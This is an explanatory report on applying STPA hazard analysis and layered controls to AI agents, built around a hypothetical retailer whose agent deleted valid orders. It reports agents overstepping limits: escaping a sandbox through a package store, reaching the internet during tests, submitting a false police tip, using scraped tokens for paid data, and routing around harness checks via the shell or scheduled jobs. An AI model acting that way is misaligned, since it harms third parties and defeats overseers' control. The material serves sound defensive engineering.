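The retailer can start from the losses it wants to prevent, much as an employer protects its money by working out who could move it and how anyone would notice if some were missing. The retailer may have only five or six losses to consider, while there are far too many possible scripts to list.

### From losses to assets and authorities

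Suppose the people at the retailer's meeting set aside the proposal to block delete commands and list losses instead. For each loss, they write down the assets whose damage, exposure or misuse would cause it. Then they list the authorities, meaning the accounts, keys and connections that let a person or program affect those assets.

| Loss | Assets | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| A customer pays for goods and never receives them | Order table, delivery addresses, warehouse status field | Database accounts of the agent, the warehouse software and the engineers |
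| Customers' personal data reaches someone with no right to it | Order table, support tickets, backups | Every account that can read these; the agent's email account; the container's network connection |
| The retailer pays out money it does not owe | Payment system, customer credits | Payment managers' logins, the finance script's account |
| Customers cannot place an order or get an answer | Order database, support mailbox | Every account that can lock or stop these |
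| The agent damages another organisation's systems | Systems the retailer does not own | The container's network connection, passwords for suppliers' websites |

The last loss is easy to overlook because it falls on somebody else. Hugging Face suffered a loss of this kind in July 2026.

The lists stay short because a database normally accepts commands only from a limited set of accounts. With ten assets and a dozen accounts, an engineer checks, for each of the 120 pairs, whether the account can change or copy the asset. The agent can write countless scripts, but any script that changes an order must use one of those accounts, unless it exploits a flaw in the database software.

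The engineer should then find out who controls each account. Anyone who can edit the finance script, possibly including the agent, can use its account to issue refunds. Someone who started from the agent's own permissions would probably miss this route.

### Hazards and constraints

These lists show who could cause a loss, but not how ordinary instructions could go wrong. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method for finding that out, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It is meant for accidents in which every part may work as designed but the parts interact badly. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs set off its landing sensors when they unfolded. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them. Like the retailer's script, the lander's software did exactly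 what its code specified. It treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

After listing losses, the team lists hazards. Leveson and Thomas advise describing a state of the whole system without naming individual components, because naming one makes other causes easier to miss. An agent with write access that follows a faulty rule is therefore too narrow a description for this step. The retailer might write:

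1. Live orders do not match what customers bought.
2. Customer data is available to someone with no right to it.
3. The retailer pays or credits money without a valid claim.
4. Orders or tickets wait longer than the retailer has promised.
5. The retailer's systems interfere with those of another organisation.

A mismatch between orders and purchases could come from the agent, but also from a supervisor's mistake or another checkout fault.

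The team inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as that live orders must match what customers bought. It adds another constraint for when this fails, requiring someone to find and correct a wrong order before the parcel is due to leave. Neither constraint specifies a solution. Leveson and Thomas warn that choosing a solution this early can lead a team to overlook better ones. The retailer's meeting began with one, blocking delete commands, which also would not help staff find a wrong order.

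### The control structure

Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what information comes back. Each controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a process model, which is its information about the current state of what it controls. The supervisor's process model consists of the supervisor's beliefs about the orders, and the agent's consists of the information about the orders in its input.

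Suppose the retailer is also considering having a supervisor approve every change to the order table. The drawing would then include these relationships:

| Controller | Commands | What it controls | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Assign a task; suspend the agent | Agent | The agent's summary, customers' complaints |
| Supervisor | Approve a change; reject a change | The agent's changes to orders | Text of the script |
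| Agent | Change records; send email | Order database, mailbox | Query results, error messages |
| Warehouse software | Release a parcel | Packing | Status field that the agent fills in |
| Engineer | Grant access; remove access | The agent's accounts | Account settings |

A line from the manager to the agent means only that the manager can give an instruction, which the agent might not follow.

Drawing the structure can expose flaws before any further analysis. Here, the supervisor can reject a harmful script but sees only its text, which does not show which orders the script will change. The warehouse software releases parcels based on a status field that the agent fills in, so a wrong status reaches packing without being checked.

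### Unsafe control actions

For each command, the team considers four ways it could lead to a hazard. The controller might not give the command, might give it when it is harmful, might give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or might continue it for too long or stop it too soon. The last possibility applies only to commands that have a duration. Here are some results for the retailer:

| What goes wrong | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
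|---|---|---|
| Not given | The manager does not suspend the agent while it is changing orders under a faulty rule | Wrong orders |
| Not given | The agent does not erase a customer's data after a valid request | Exposed data |
| Given wrongly | The agent deletes, cancels or overwrites an order that the customer meant to place | Wrong orders |
| Given wrongly | The supervisor approves a script that will change valid orders | Wrong orders |
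| Wrong time or order | The agent writes an old copy of an order back to the table after the customer has amended it | Wrong orders |
| Wrong duration | The agent's change keeps the order table locked while the warehouse needs to update it | Delayed orders |

Each entry includes the circumstances of the action because changing an order, for example, is harmless when the customer has asked for it. The entry must describe the actual circumstances, even if the controller believes something different. The entry about the amended order therefore applies even if the agent's input doesn't mention the amendment.

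None of these entries depends on which script the agent writes. A script that sets an order's quantity to zero belongs in the same row as one that deletes the order. The control structure contains nine commands, so the team has 36 combinations to consider, however many scripts the agent could write.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This claim covers only the ways a listed command can go wrong. The team may still have missed a command, or a circumstance in which a command is harmful. For example, a team that forgets that customers can amend their orders will not find the problem with old copies.

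### Loss scenarios

Finally, the team works out how each hazard could come about. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, presents a newer way of doing this, which Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, summarise as four questions. Applied to the supervisor's approvals, they might produce these answers:

1. Why might the supervisor decide wrongly with correct information? There are 200 changes a day to review, so the supervisor approves them in batches.
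2. Why might the information be wrong or missing? The screen shows the script but not the orders it will change.
3. Why might a correct decision not be carried out? The supervisor rejects a change, but the harness holds back only calls to the database tool, and the agent makes the same change through the shell.
4. Why might a decision be carried out and still not prevent the hazard? The harness blocks the script, but a scheduled job that the agent created earlier makes the same changes overnight.

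The amended order has a different cause. Suppose the agent reads the order table at 9:00, and a customer changes a delivery address at 9:05. At 9:10 the agent's script updates the order's status by writing back the whole row as it stood at 9:00. This overwrites the new address, so the parcel goes to the old one. The script contains no delete command, and a supervisor who read it at 9:01 would have found nothing wrong.

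These scenarios lead to two requirements. The supervisor must see which orders a script will affect before approving it, and the agent must confirm that an order is unchanged before writing to it. A block on delete commands would be less useful because it would prevent none of these scenarios and would make one entry in the table, the failure to erase a customer's data, more likely.

### STPA applied to AI agents

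In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a hypothetical AI company whose agent writes code and runs experiments using confidential research. The scenario came from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards but pursued only the loss of intellectual property and the hazard of the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then traced four unsafe control actions to possible causes.

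Some of these causes had little to do with the model. Staff under pressure to finish research might delay a shutdown, or the security team might lack the authority to insist on one. A command to clear the agent's memory might fail unnoticed because nothing checks whether it worked. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human reviewer to approve something harmful. Tests of the model alone would not reveal the pressure on staff or the missing check.

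Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. The evidence for this is limited, because the safety case sketch was never meant to be exhaustive and nobody analysed the same scenario with another method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. Mylius also assumed that a threat model already existed and took the hazards from it. The four hazards listed in the paper all describe something the agent does, which is narrower than Leveson and Thomas recommend. For example, the hazard Mylius analysed would not cover an employee pasting the agent's confidential output into an outside website, although this would cause the same loss.

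Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. The three controllers in their control structure were an oversight team, a software engineer and the agent. They derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands, then used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios. They checked these scenarios but found them too detailed to work with, so they had another instance of the model group them into about 30 types.

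In one type, a controller removes a permission but the agent keeps it through a credential issued before the change. The retailer could test for this by removing the agent's write access and checking whether an open session can still change orders. In another type, information that was correct when the controller received it has since gone out of date, as with the amended order.

Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, so they present their scenarios as candidates to investigate and do not rank them. They warn that using a language model may have influenced which scenarios they considered. They also expect different analysts to produce different drawings and hazards from the same sources. Two teams at the retailer could therefore compare their drawings before combining them, and explain any line that appears in only one.

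Even a drawing with three controllers produced more scenarios than a small company could investigate properly. Mylius suggests narrowing the work when the team looks for unsafe control actions, by pursuing only those that could lead to the most serious losses. The retailer might start with exposed customer data, which it cannot retrieve, and leave delayed orders until later.

Mylius also cites a trial at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects that, if discovered earlier, would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. The small effort required is encouraging, but the estimate of preventable incidents comes from an account that Thomas, the handbook's co-author, helped to write.

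### Comparison with HAZOP and FMEA

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts by listing a system's components, then works out how each could fail and traces the effects up to the whole system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) uses a version in which analysts score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 5. They multiply the scores to get a number between 1 and 125 for comparing risks.

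A HAZOP team needs parts with a stated purpose, and an FMEA team needs a list of components and what each one does. An STPA team needs a list of losses and hazards, and at least one controller, one command and one thing that the controller controls. The retailer can supply the STPA inputs today, but it cannot tell a HAZOP team the purpose of a script the agent has not yet written, or list that script as a component for an FMEA team. Carlucci and colleagues set both older methods aside partly because HAZOP assumes clearly defined parts and FMEA is less suited to dangers that come from interactions.

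An FMEA team could treat the whole agent as one component and list "deletes valid orders" as a way it can fail, since software versions of FMEA include incorrect behaviour. But the team would probably think of this failure because it has already happened, and would have little basis for scoring the probability of a new one. HAZOP and FMEA are more useful for the parts that the retailer can describe fully, such as the backup system.

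Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. Comparisons by other researchers carry more weight, because Leveson developed the method and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Twenty-one students, randomly divided into three groups of seven, analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but inexperienced analysts needed more time with it. The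 methods did not differ significantly in how easy they were to use or understand.

These results support the handbook's claim about coverage but not its claim about cost, at least for beginners. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured how many different requirements the students found, but a longer list may omit the most important one.

Sulaman and colleagues' findings were less favourable to STPA. They applied FMEA to a car's collision avoidance system and got results similar to those of an earlier STPA analysis of the same system. The study was qualitative and covered only one system, so differences in the analysts' skill could have hidden a difference between the methods.

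Neither study tested HAZOP, and the analysts in both had a description of a system with a fixed design, so the studies provide little evidence about agents with shell access. The better reason for the retailer to use STPA is that the retailer can supply what the method needs.

### Connections missing from the drawing

The main objection to STPA is that it still depends on the drawing. If the team leaves out a connection, they will not examine the commands and information that pass through it. The retailer's drawing has no line between the agent and the payment system, and none between two copies of the agent. A drawing of OpenAI's test environment might have shown the package store only as a source of software, but agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet.

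Leveson and Thomas say that a team can begin with an incomplete drawing and that STPA will help it find missing controls and feedback. This works when a known controller lacks something it needs, such as the supervisor who cannot see the affected orders. It helps less with connections nobody intended. The handbook says that a control structure does not usually show purely physical relationships, such as two components being close enough for a fire to spread. Two programs that share a folder have a similar relationship, because neither commands the other but one can change a file the other uses.

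Connections to other companies are even harder to draw. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. The retailer can draw a courier's agent as a box, but it may not know which other agents the courier's agent deals with.

Describing hazards by their effects reduces the need for a complete list of actions. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled the car if it moved with the engine off. The devices disabled cars travelling on ferries in Washington state, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. A drawing of the car, the driver and a thief would not have included a ferry. But a team that asked when the device might wrongly disable a car would have had to consider why a car might move with its engine off, and might then have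 thought of ferries.

The same approach helps with refunds. The hazard "the retailer pays money without a valid claim" covers a refund sent through the finance script or any undiscovered route. Staff can detect the hazard by comparing payments with claims, even if they don't know how a payment was made. This works less well for leaked data, because copying a record does not change it and the retailer may see no effect until the data appears elsewhere.

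The team can also assume that a component has stopped doing its job and work out what the agent could then do, without knowing the cause. If the container does not confine the agent, for example, the agent may be able to reach whatever else is on the same server. If that includes a key to the payment system, the agent can issue refunds. Leveson and Thomas similarly recommend listing an unsafe control action even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work.

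With eight components, the team has eight such cases to consider, plus another 28 if it examines every pair. Pairs matter when one cause can affect both components. For example, a misleading summary from the agent could deceive both the manager and the supervisor.

Some questions will remain unanswered when the meeting ends. The team should record each as an open item with an owner and a date, such as "Can the container reach the backup server? Infrastructure engineer, by Friday." Until the engineer answers, the team should assume the connection exists. Where published safety policies did not specify who was responsible for a decision, Carlucci and colleagues similarly recorded the omission instead of guessing.

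The owner should mark an item complete only after checking the system itself. At Geismar, a tracking system listed a recommendation as complete although the valves on the standby reboiler were closed.

Once the agent is working again, an engineer at the retailer could compare the accounts, files and network addresses in the logs with the lines on the drawing every week and add any that are missing. If OpenAI's staff had added the agents' message board to a drawing in May 2026, the next analysis would have had to consider what the agents could send each other. But the logs contain only connections that the agent has used and the logging has captured, so the retailer's log would add few lines to the drawing until it records the effects of scripts.

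## Which controls still work on actions nobody listed?

The retailer's drawing will have gaps even after months of corrections, so the agent may eventually do something that appears on no list. Only some controls would stop it, depending largely on whether they act on a command's wording or its effect.

### Instructions

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never delete an order without asking", which takes minutes to write. But the writer has to foresee the action or find a principle broad enough to cover it. Otherwise, the model has to infer what the writer would have wanted, and the instruction can't stop it if it infers wrongly.

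Anthropic gave an example in a report of 9 October 2026 on what its models had done on live websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to the company's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip from someone who supposedly remembered seeing a person "matching the description". Search Engine Journal notes that the page described no suspect. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example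 content rather than trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change.

A ban on submitting forms would have covered this case, but an explicit ban can fail too. In another evaluation, Anthropic told the same model to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway because it wrongly expected the website to show one more confirmation page.

Instructions can still make a large difference. OpenAI found that a model's attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness and instructions. With those of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they could fall to less than 1% of the rate under the short, generic instructions used in research. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so the figures don't show how much the instructions contributed. They also show only the relative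 drop. If a model attacked something in 20% of runs, a hundredfold drop would still leave two attacks in every 1,000 runs. A retailer might accept that rate for clumsy emails but not for break-ins at another company.

### Denylists and allowlists

The harness can also check each tool call against a policy before passing it on. If the policy is a denylist, it blocks only the actions on the list, so the agent can still take any other action it can reach.

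Suppose R contains four actions: delete an order, cancel an order, overwrite an order and email a customer. The denylist, B, blocks deleting an order and issuing a refund, so R − B contains cancelling, overwriting and emailing. The refund entry has no effect because the agent can't issue refunds. A longer denylist is therefore not necessarily stronger, and without a full list of R, nobody can calculate how much it leaves open. If a new tool adds an action to R, that action stays open until somebody adds it to the denylist.

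Microsoft's ten-minute tutorial uses a denylist of text patterns and a maximum of ten tool calls. The maximum applies even if nobody foresaw what the calls would do, but one call can run a script that changes thousands of orders. The retailer would do better to have the database count changed orders and limit those instead. A cap of 50 an hour would limit the damage over a twelve-hour night to 600 orders, whereas without a cap a fast script could delete 720,000 in two hours.

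An allowlist is the set of actions the policy permits, A. If every action goes through the check, the agent can do only what is in both R and A. An action that nobody thought of is not on the list, so the check blocks it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) recommends refusing by default because a mistake in an allowlist tends to block something legitimate, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a denylist tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed.

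Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for the condition that every action goes through the check. Let M be the set of actions that go through it. The agent can then do everything that is in all three of R, M and A, plus everything in R − M, where the policy has no effect. Suppose the retailer's policy lets the agent's database tool only flag suspected duplicates, but the agent can also reach the database from its shell with the old password. Every change to an order is then in R − M, so the allowlist looks strict but doesn't protect any orders.

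An engineer can look for such routes by asking whether the check covers each asset and authority on the list. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned against relying on the remembered result of an earlier check, because somebody may have withdrawn the permission since then. Carlucci and colleagues describe a modern version of this problem in a scenario where an agent keeps access through an old credential.

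An allowlist also needs narrow entries. If one entry is "run shell commands", A is almost as large as R. With narrow entries, every new kind of work has to wait until somebody adds an entry for it, and staff who are tired of waiting will ask for broad entries.

### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Neither kind of list prevents harm that comes from a sequence of permitted steps. A monitor that remembers earlier steps can prevent some of it. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and halting the program before it breaks them. The monitor must judge each run on its own, using only the steps so far. Any violation must also happen at a definite step, and no later step can undo it.

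The rule "Never change an order that has been shipped" meets these conditions, but "Answer every ticket eventually" doesn't, because the agent might still answer an old ticket tomorrow, so no step definitely breaks the rule. A 24-hour deadline would make the moment of violation clear, but halting the agent then wouldn't answer the ticket.

Rules about information are harder to enforce. Suppose the retailer wants the agent's emails to reveal nothing about other customers. A strict test would compare each email with the one the agent would have written if those customers' data had been different, but a monitor can only check the run that happened. The retailer can instead enforce a more restrictive rule, such as forbidding the email once the agent has read other customers' records, but this will also block some harmless emails.

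Rice's theorem implies that no program can predict for every script whether it will ever delete an order. Schneider's result is more encouraging for the retailer, because a monitor at the database can block the delete command when the script sends it, without having to predict it. This is a good reason to check commands when they reach the database rather than search scripts before they run.

### A rule for the retailer's emails

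The retailer could adopt this rule. Once the agent has read a customer's records during a task, it may email only that customer. If it has read the records of several customers, a supervisor must approve an email to any of them, and nobody else may receive one. To apply the rule, the monitor keeps a list of the customers whose records the agent has read:

| Step | List after the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
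| Read Ana's order | Ana | Allowed |
| Email Ana | Ana | Allowed |
| Read Ben's order | Ana, Ben | Allowed |
| Email Ana | Ana, Ben | Held for the supervisor |
| Email an outside address | Ana, Ben | Refused |

The rule applies however the agent put the email together. It will sometimes hold a harmless one, for example if the agent looked at Ben's order only to check that it wasn't a duplicate of Ana's. If it holds 10 harmless emails out of 200 a day, that is a manageable number for the supervisor to read.

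The database must report to the monitor every record that a script reads. The email tool must be the only way for data to leave, which is complete mediation again. The monitor can clear the list at the end of a task only if the agent starts the next task without notes or files from the last. The monitor must also run outside the agent because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, an agent that can write code could in principle bypass a check that runs as part of its own program.

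In the general version, a rule takes four inputs: which agent is acting, its steps so far, the step it proposes, and the state of the organisation. The rule returns a probability that the step breaks a policy. The retailer's rule is a simple case that doesn't use the state of the organisation. The financial firm with separate agents for advisers and traders would need that input, because the monitor has to track what both agents have read.

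### Reduced credentials

If the agent's database account can't change orders, the database will reject any script that tries to, even one nobody anticipated. To set this up, an engineer needs to know what access each task requires, which is much easier to find out than what the agent might do with that access. The retailer could give the agent an account that reads orders and adds entries to a separate table of suspected duplicates. The main drawback is that the change disrupts work that depended on the old access, which may include tasks nobody has written down.

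Database permissions are often too coarse. If an agent needs to change delivery addresses to answer tickets, and its account can write to the whole order table, it can also set every order's quantity to zero. The retailer would need to limit the account's write permission to the address column.

The limit also covers only the credentials the retailer issued. In one of Anthropic's October cases, the model Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens that a local government's website sends to visitors' browsers. It used them to query the server directly and obtained public data normally available only for a fee. An inventory of the agent's own accounts would not have included those tokens.

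Hindustan Times reported in autumn 2026, citing unnamed sources, that several large and mid-sized US banks had tightened the limits on their agents after the Hugging Face incident. The banks restricted the agents' credentials and the systems they may use, separated the agents from critical systems, and isolated test environments from daily operations. They limited how long agents may run and how much work they may do. They also keep passwords, activity records and the main security controls out of the agents' reach, so that an agent can't alter the evidence of what it did.

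Few of these measures depend on knowing what an agent will try. Some already existed, and the banks tested or extended them. None of these banks had suffered such an incident, and the sources gave no figures. The report is therefore evidence of which measures cautious companies chose, but not of how well those measures work.

### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what code inside it can reach. Anthropic argues for firm limits of this kind on an agent's files, network connections and ability to run programs, according to InfoQ (2026). Training, instructions and filters influence what a model does but can't guarantee it. To set the limits, engineers need to know which resources the agent's work requires, such as two databases and one mail server. A script that nobody foresaw can still run, but it can't affect anything beyond those limits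 unless it escapes the sandbox.

In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, having already done so for some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. The cut-off will last until the company confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch the behaviour it reported. If the cut-off had been in place in July, the false tip could not have reached the police, even though nobody had thought to forbid sending one.

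These controls also stop some work. Anthropic dropped some public evaluations, took others offline and restricted what Claude can do with tools such as its web page fetcher. Developers commonly compare models using web search benchmarks, which run on the live internet by default. OpenAI's stricter environments required substantial engineering and caused significant costs and delays to its research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many of its workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them. In its report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its products for customers, who often need an agent because it can use the web.

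Sandboxes fail because of configuration errors, flaws, and connections that have to stay open. On 9 July, one of OpenAI's agents gained full control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) around its sandbox. A separate network control then blocked its attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through the internal package store, which it could still reach. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run behind two network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding computer cluster. It also restricts or replaces the services that remain reachable. InfoQ reports that Anthropic also had to revise its designs after failures along permitted connections.

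A sandbox does not stop an agent from misusing access that its task requires. According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access. The retailer's agent likewise deleted valid orders through a database connection it was supposed to have.

### Monitoring

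A monitor that only raises alarms doesn't prevent the first harmful action, but it may limit how many follow. Someone has to describe in advance what should raise an alarm, but the description can cover a place or a result without naming the action. OpenAI is adding tripwires, which are decoys that no legitimate task would touch. The retailer could add a fictitious customer to its database. If the agent reads that record, something is probably wrong, whichever script it used.

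OpenAI also runs classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this system adds 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it monitors, though the increase varies between workloads. The estimate covers only monitored inference, so if that made up half of a project's computing, the total would rise by 10%.

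The estimate doesn't include the time people spend responding to alarms. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 2,000 harmless tool calls a day and a monitor wrongly flags 1% of them. At five minutes each, the 20 false alarms take an hour and forty minutes a day, and whoever handles them will be tempted to rush.

Monitoring records can also reveal problems too late. According to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model sent it, and told the department on 7 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Reviewing the records ten weeks later can help the company respond, but checking each form before it was sent might have prevented the submission.

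A search of old records can also miss whatever its first filter excludes. After the intrusions it disclosed in the summer, Anthropic filtered about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that matched. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but it is weaker evidence about the transcripts that the filter excluded. The search also wasn't designed to count milder cases like the false tip.

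Anthropic has since added measures that detect and block the behaviour described in its October report. They run during most of its evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models as agents. In the company's tests, they blocked every reported case.

### Human approval

Approval can work on unlisted actions if the harness sends them to a person. If the retailer's harness requires approval only for deletions, a script that cancels orders runs without approval. If it requires approval for everything except a short list of harmless actions, the supervisor sees the script before it runs, but must understand what it does to judge it.

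Kaptein and colleagues doubt that approval does much on its own. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can seriously review. An agent may also have broken a rule before it asks for approval, so even a careful decision about the last step comes too late. And someone manipulating the agent can lead it to the request through steps that each look innocent. Kaptein and colleagues recommend asking for approval selectively and showing the reviewer the relevant history. At the retailer, the supervisor would need nearly seven hours to review 200 changes, but could instead review only the ten emails that the sequence rule holds back each day.

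Another model can do part of the job. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines tool calls that need elevated permissions, then asks the user or blocks the call. When OpenAI tried this on records of the Hugging Face incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. If the first flag stops a run, it also prevents any later actions the reviewer would have missed. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI knew what these runs contained.

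A supervisor's approval rate is a poor measure of how careful they are. A supervisor who approves 98% of changes may be inattentive, or 98% of the changes may be fine. The retailer can find out by adding test requests that it knows are harmful and making sure they can't run. If the supervisor approves 5 out of 20, the error rate on such requests is about 25%, though 20 tests give only a rough estimate.

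### Reversible operations

The retailer can also make mistakes easier to undo. If the database keeps the old version of every row, staff can restore an order after any script has deleted, cancelled or overwritten it. They need to know which data to save and which changes the agent made, but not what the agent might do. A nightly backup is less useful, because restoring the whole database also removes every order placed since the backup. Saving each version takes more storage, and someone has to practise restoring orders before an urgent case comes up.

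Keeping old versions of customers' data can be a problem, because when a customer validly asks the retailer to erase personal data, the retailer must erase the saved copies too.

Many effects happen outside the database. Restoring the order table won't bring back a parcel or undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger, and Anthropic could not have withdrawn the false tip by resetting its own computers. The retailer can delay such actions. If emails are held for 15 minutes, staff can cancel them when an alarm sounds. This makes replies slightly later, and it doesn't help if the alarm comes the next morning. The agent must also be unable to alter the held emails or the saved versions.

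### Shutdown

Stopping the agent works against any action if somebody notices in time and the stop reaches everything the agent has started. The retailer needs to close the container, cancel the agent's passwords, end its open sessions and remove any scheduled jobs it created. Several of the banks are reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect an agent from other systems and identify the processes it created. OpenAI is building tools that let responders stop evaluations by workload, type of agent or task instead of tracking down each run.

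The faster an agent acts, the less a shutdown can prevent. A script that deletes 100 orders a second will delete 1,000 in the ten seconds it takes a person to find the button. The cap of 50 changed orders an hour would limit the loss in that time to 50.

A shutdown also interrupts legitimate work, perhaps halfway through a change. People will hesitate to shut the agent down if nobody else can do its job. The banks are therefore testing backup processes for functions such as loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. At the retailer, the backup could be a night rota for support staff and a way for the warehouse to release parcels without the agent's status field.

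### Layers that share a weakness

Since every control can fail, companies use several. OpenAI now argues that each security goal needs overlapping, independent controls. The value of a second control depends heavily on how independent it is of the first.

Suppose two layers each fail to stop 10% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, both layers fail in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If instead a fifth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats both, that cause alone makes both fail in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of cases. Each layer also fails from independent causes in 8% of cases, and these failures coincide in 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64%. The total is about 2.6%, more than two and a half times the figure for fully independent layers. If every failure had a shared cause, the total would be 10% and the second layer would add no protection.

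The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July show how two layers of control can depend on the same belief, in this case that the test was sealed off from the internet. Anthropic says its instructions told Claude that it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look for the answer. The machines were connected, and neither Anthropic nor the company that built the evaluations knew. People who believe a test is sealed off have little reason to write instructions for the outside world. Telling Claude that it had no access may also have made it easier for the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic says that checking every internet route beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the connection sooner. Both checks would have been useful because they did not rely on the belief that the test was sealed off.

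The retailer can look for such links by checking each pair of controls for anything that would defeat both. For example, the monitor and the supervisor may both rely on a log that the agent can edit. A second copy of the model is a weak reviewer because whatever misleads the first copy may also mislead the second.

Percentages like these also apply only to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 2.6% chance of getting past both layers, an agent that made 100 attempts would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since retrying a closed route doesn't open it. But for an agent that keeps looking for different routes, this calculation is closer to the real risk than the single-attempt figure is, so the first refused attempt should raise an alarm.

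The best place for the retailer to start is the agent's write access and external email, because limits on these also apply to scripts nobody has thought of. Saved versions and a practised shutdown come next, for the changes the agent still has to make. Better instructions are worth adding on the first day because they take little effort.

| Control | What people must know in advance | What happens to an unlisted action | Main cost | How it fails |
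|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The action, or a principle that covers it | The model infers what the writer wanted | Very low | Gaps in the wording; the model misjudges the situation |
| Denylist | Each action to block | It goes ahead | Low, but it needs constant additions | Anything missing from the list |
| Allowlist | The actions that the work needs | The harness refuses it | New work waits for approval | Broad entries; routes that avoid the check |
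| Rule over sequences | Which combinations are dangerous | The monitor stops it if it completes such a combination | Some harmless work stops | Steps the monitor can't see |
| Reduced credentials | The access each task needs | The receiving system refuses it if it needs more access | Undocumented work may break | Coarse permissions; credentials from elsewhere |
| Sandbox and network limits | The connections each task needs | It runs, but its effects should stay inside | Engineering; loss of online work | Configuration errors; flaws; permitted connections |
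| Monitoring | What trouble looks like | It happens, and an alarm may follow | Computing; time spent on false alarms | Late or missed alarms |
| Human approval | When to ask and what to show | A person judges it, if the harness asks | Staff time; slower work | Too many requests; missing context |
| Reversible operations | Which data to save | Staff undo it if its effects stayed in that data | Storage; delay; practice | Effects outside; late discovery |
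| Shutdown | Everything the agent has started | It stops once somebody acts | Loss of service | Slow response; jobs left running |

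## What evidence justifies returning the agent to service?

Suppose the retailer has given its agent a narrower database account, restricted its outside email and started saving old versions of every order. A manager must now decide whether to return the agent to service. As in a chemical plant's pre-startup review, an engineer can check that the installed controls match the design, for example by logging in with the agent's new password and trying to delete an order. If the database blocks the deletion, the account works as intended. But the manager still doesn't know how often the agent will do harm with its remaining access.

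The retailer can review old records, replay the incident, try to defeat the new controls, or run a limited trial. The agent can pass any of these checks and still be dangerous.

### Searching past records

A search of old records can show whether an incident was the only one of its kind, and it often finds others. OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since the Hugging Face intrusion and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

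Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of individual runs) from cybersecurity evaluations in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. To save time, it had relied on an AI agent for the search, and the agent missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other developers could search on this scale, and even Anthropic did not find the fourth incident until August.

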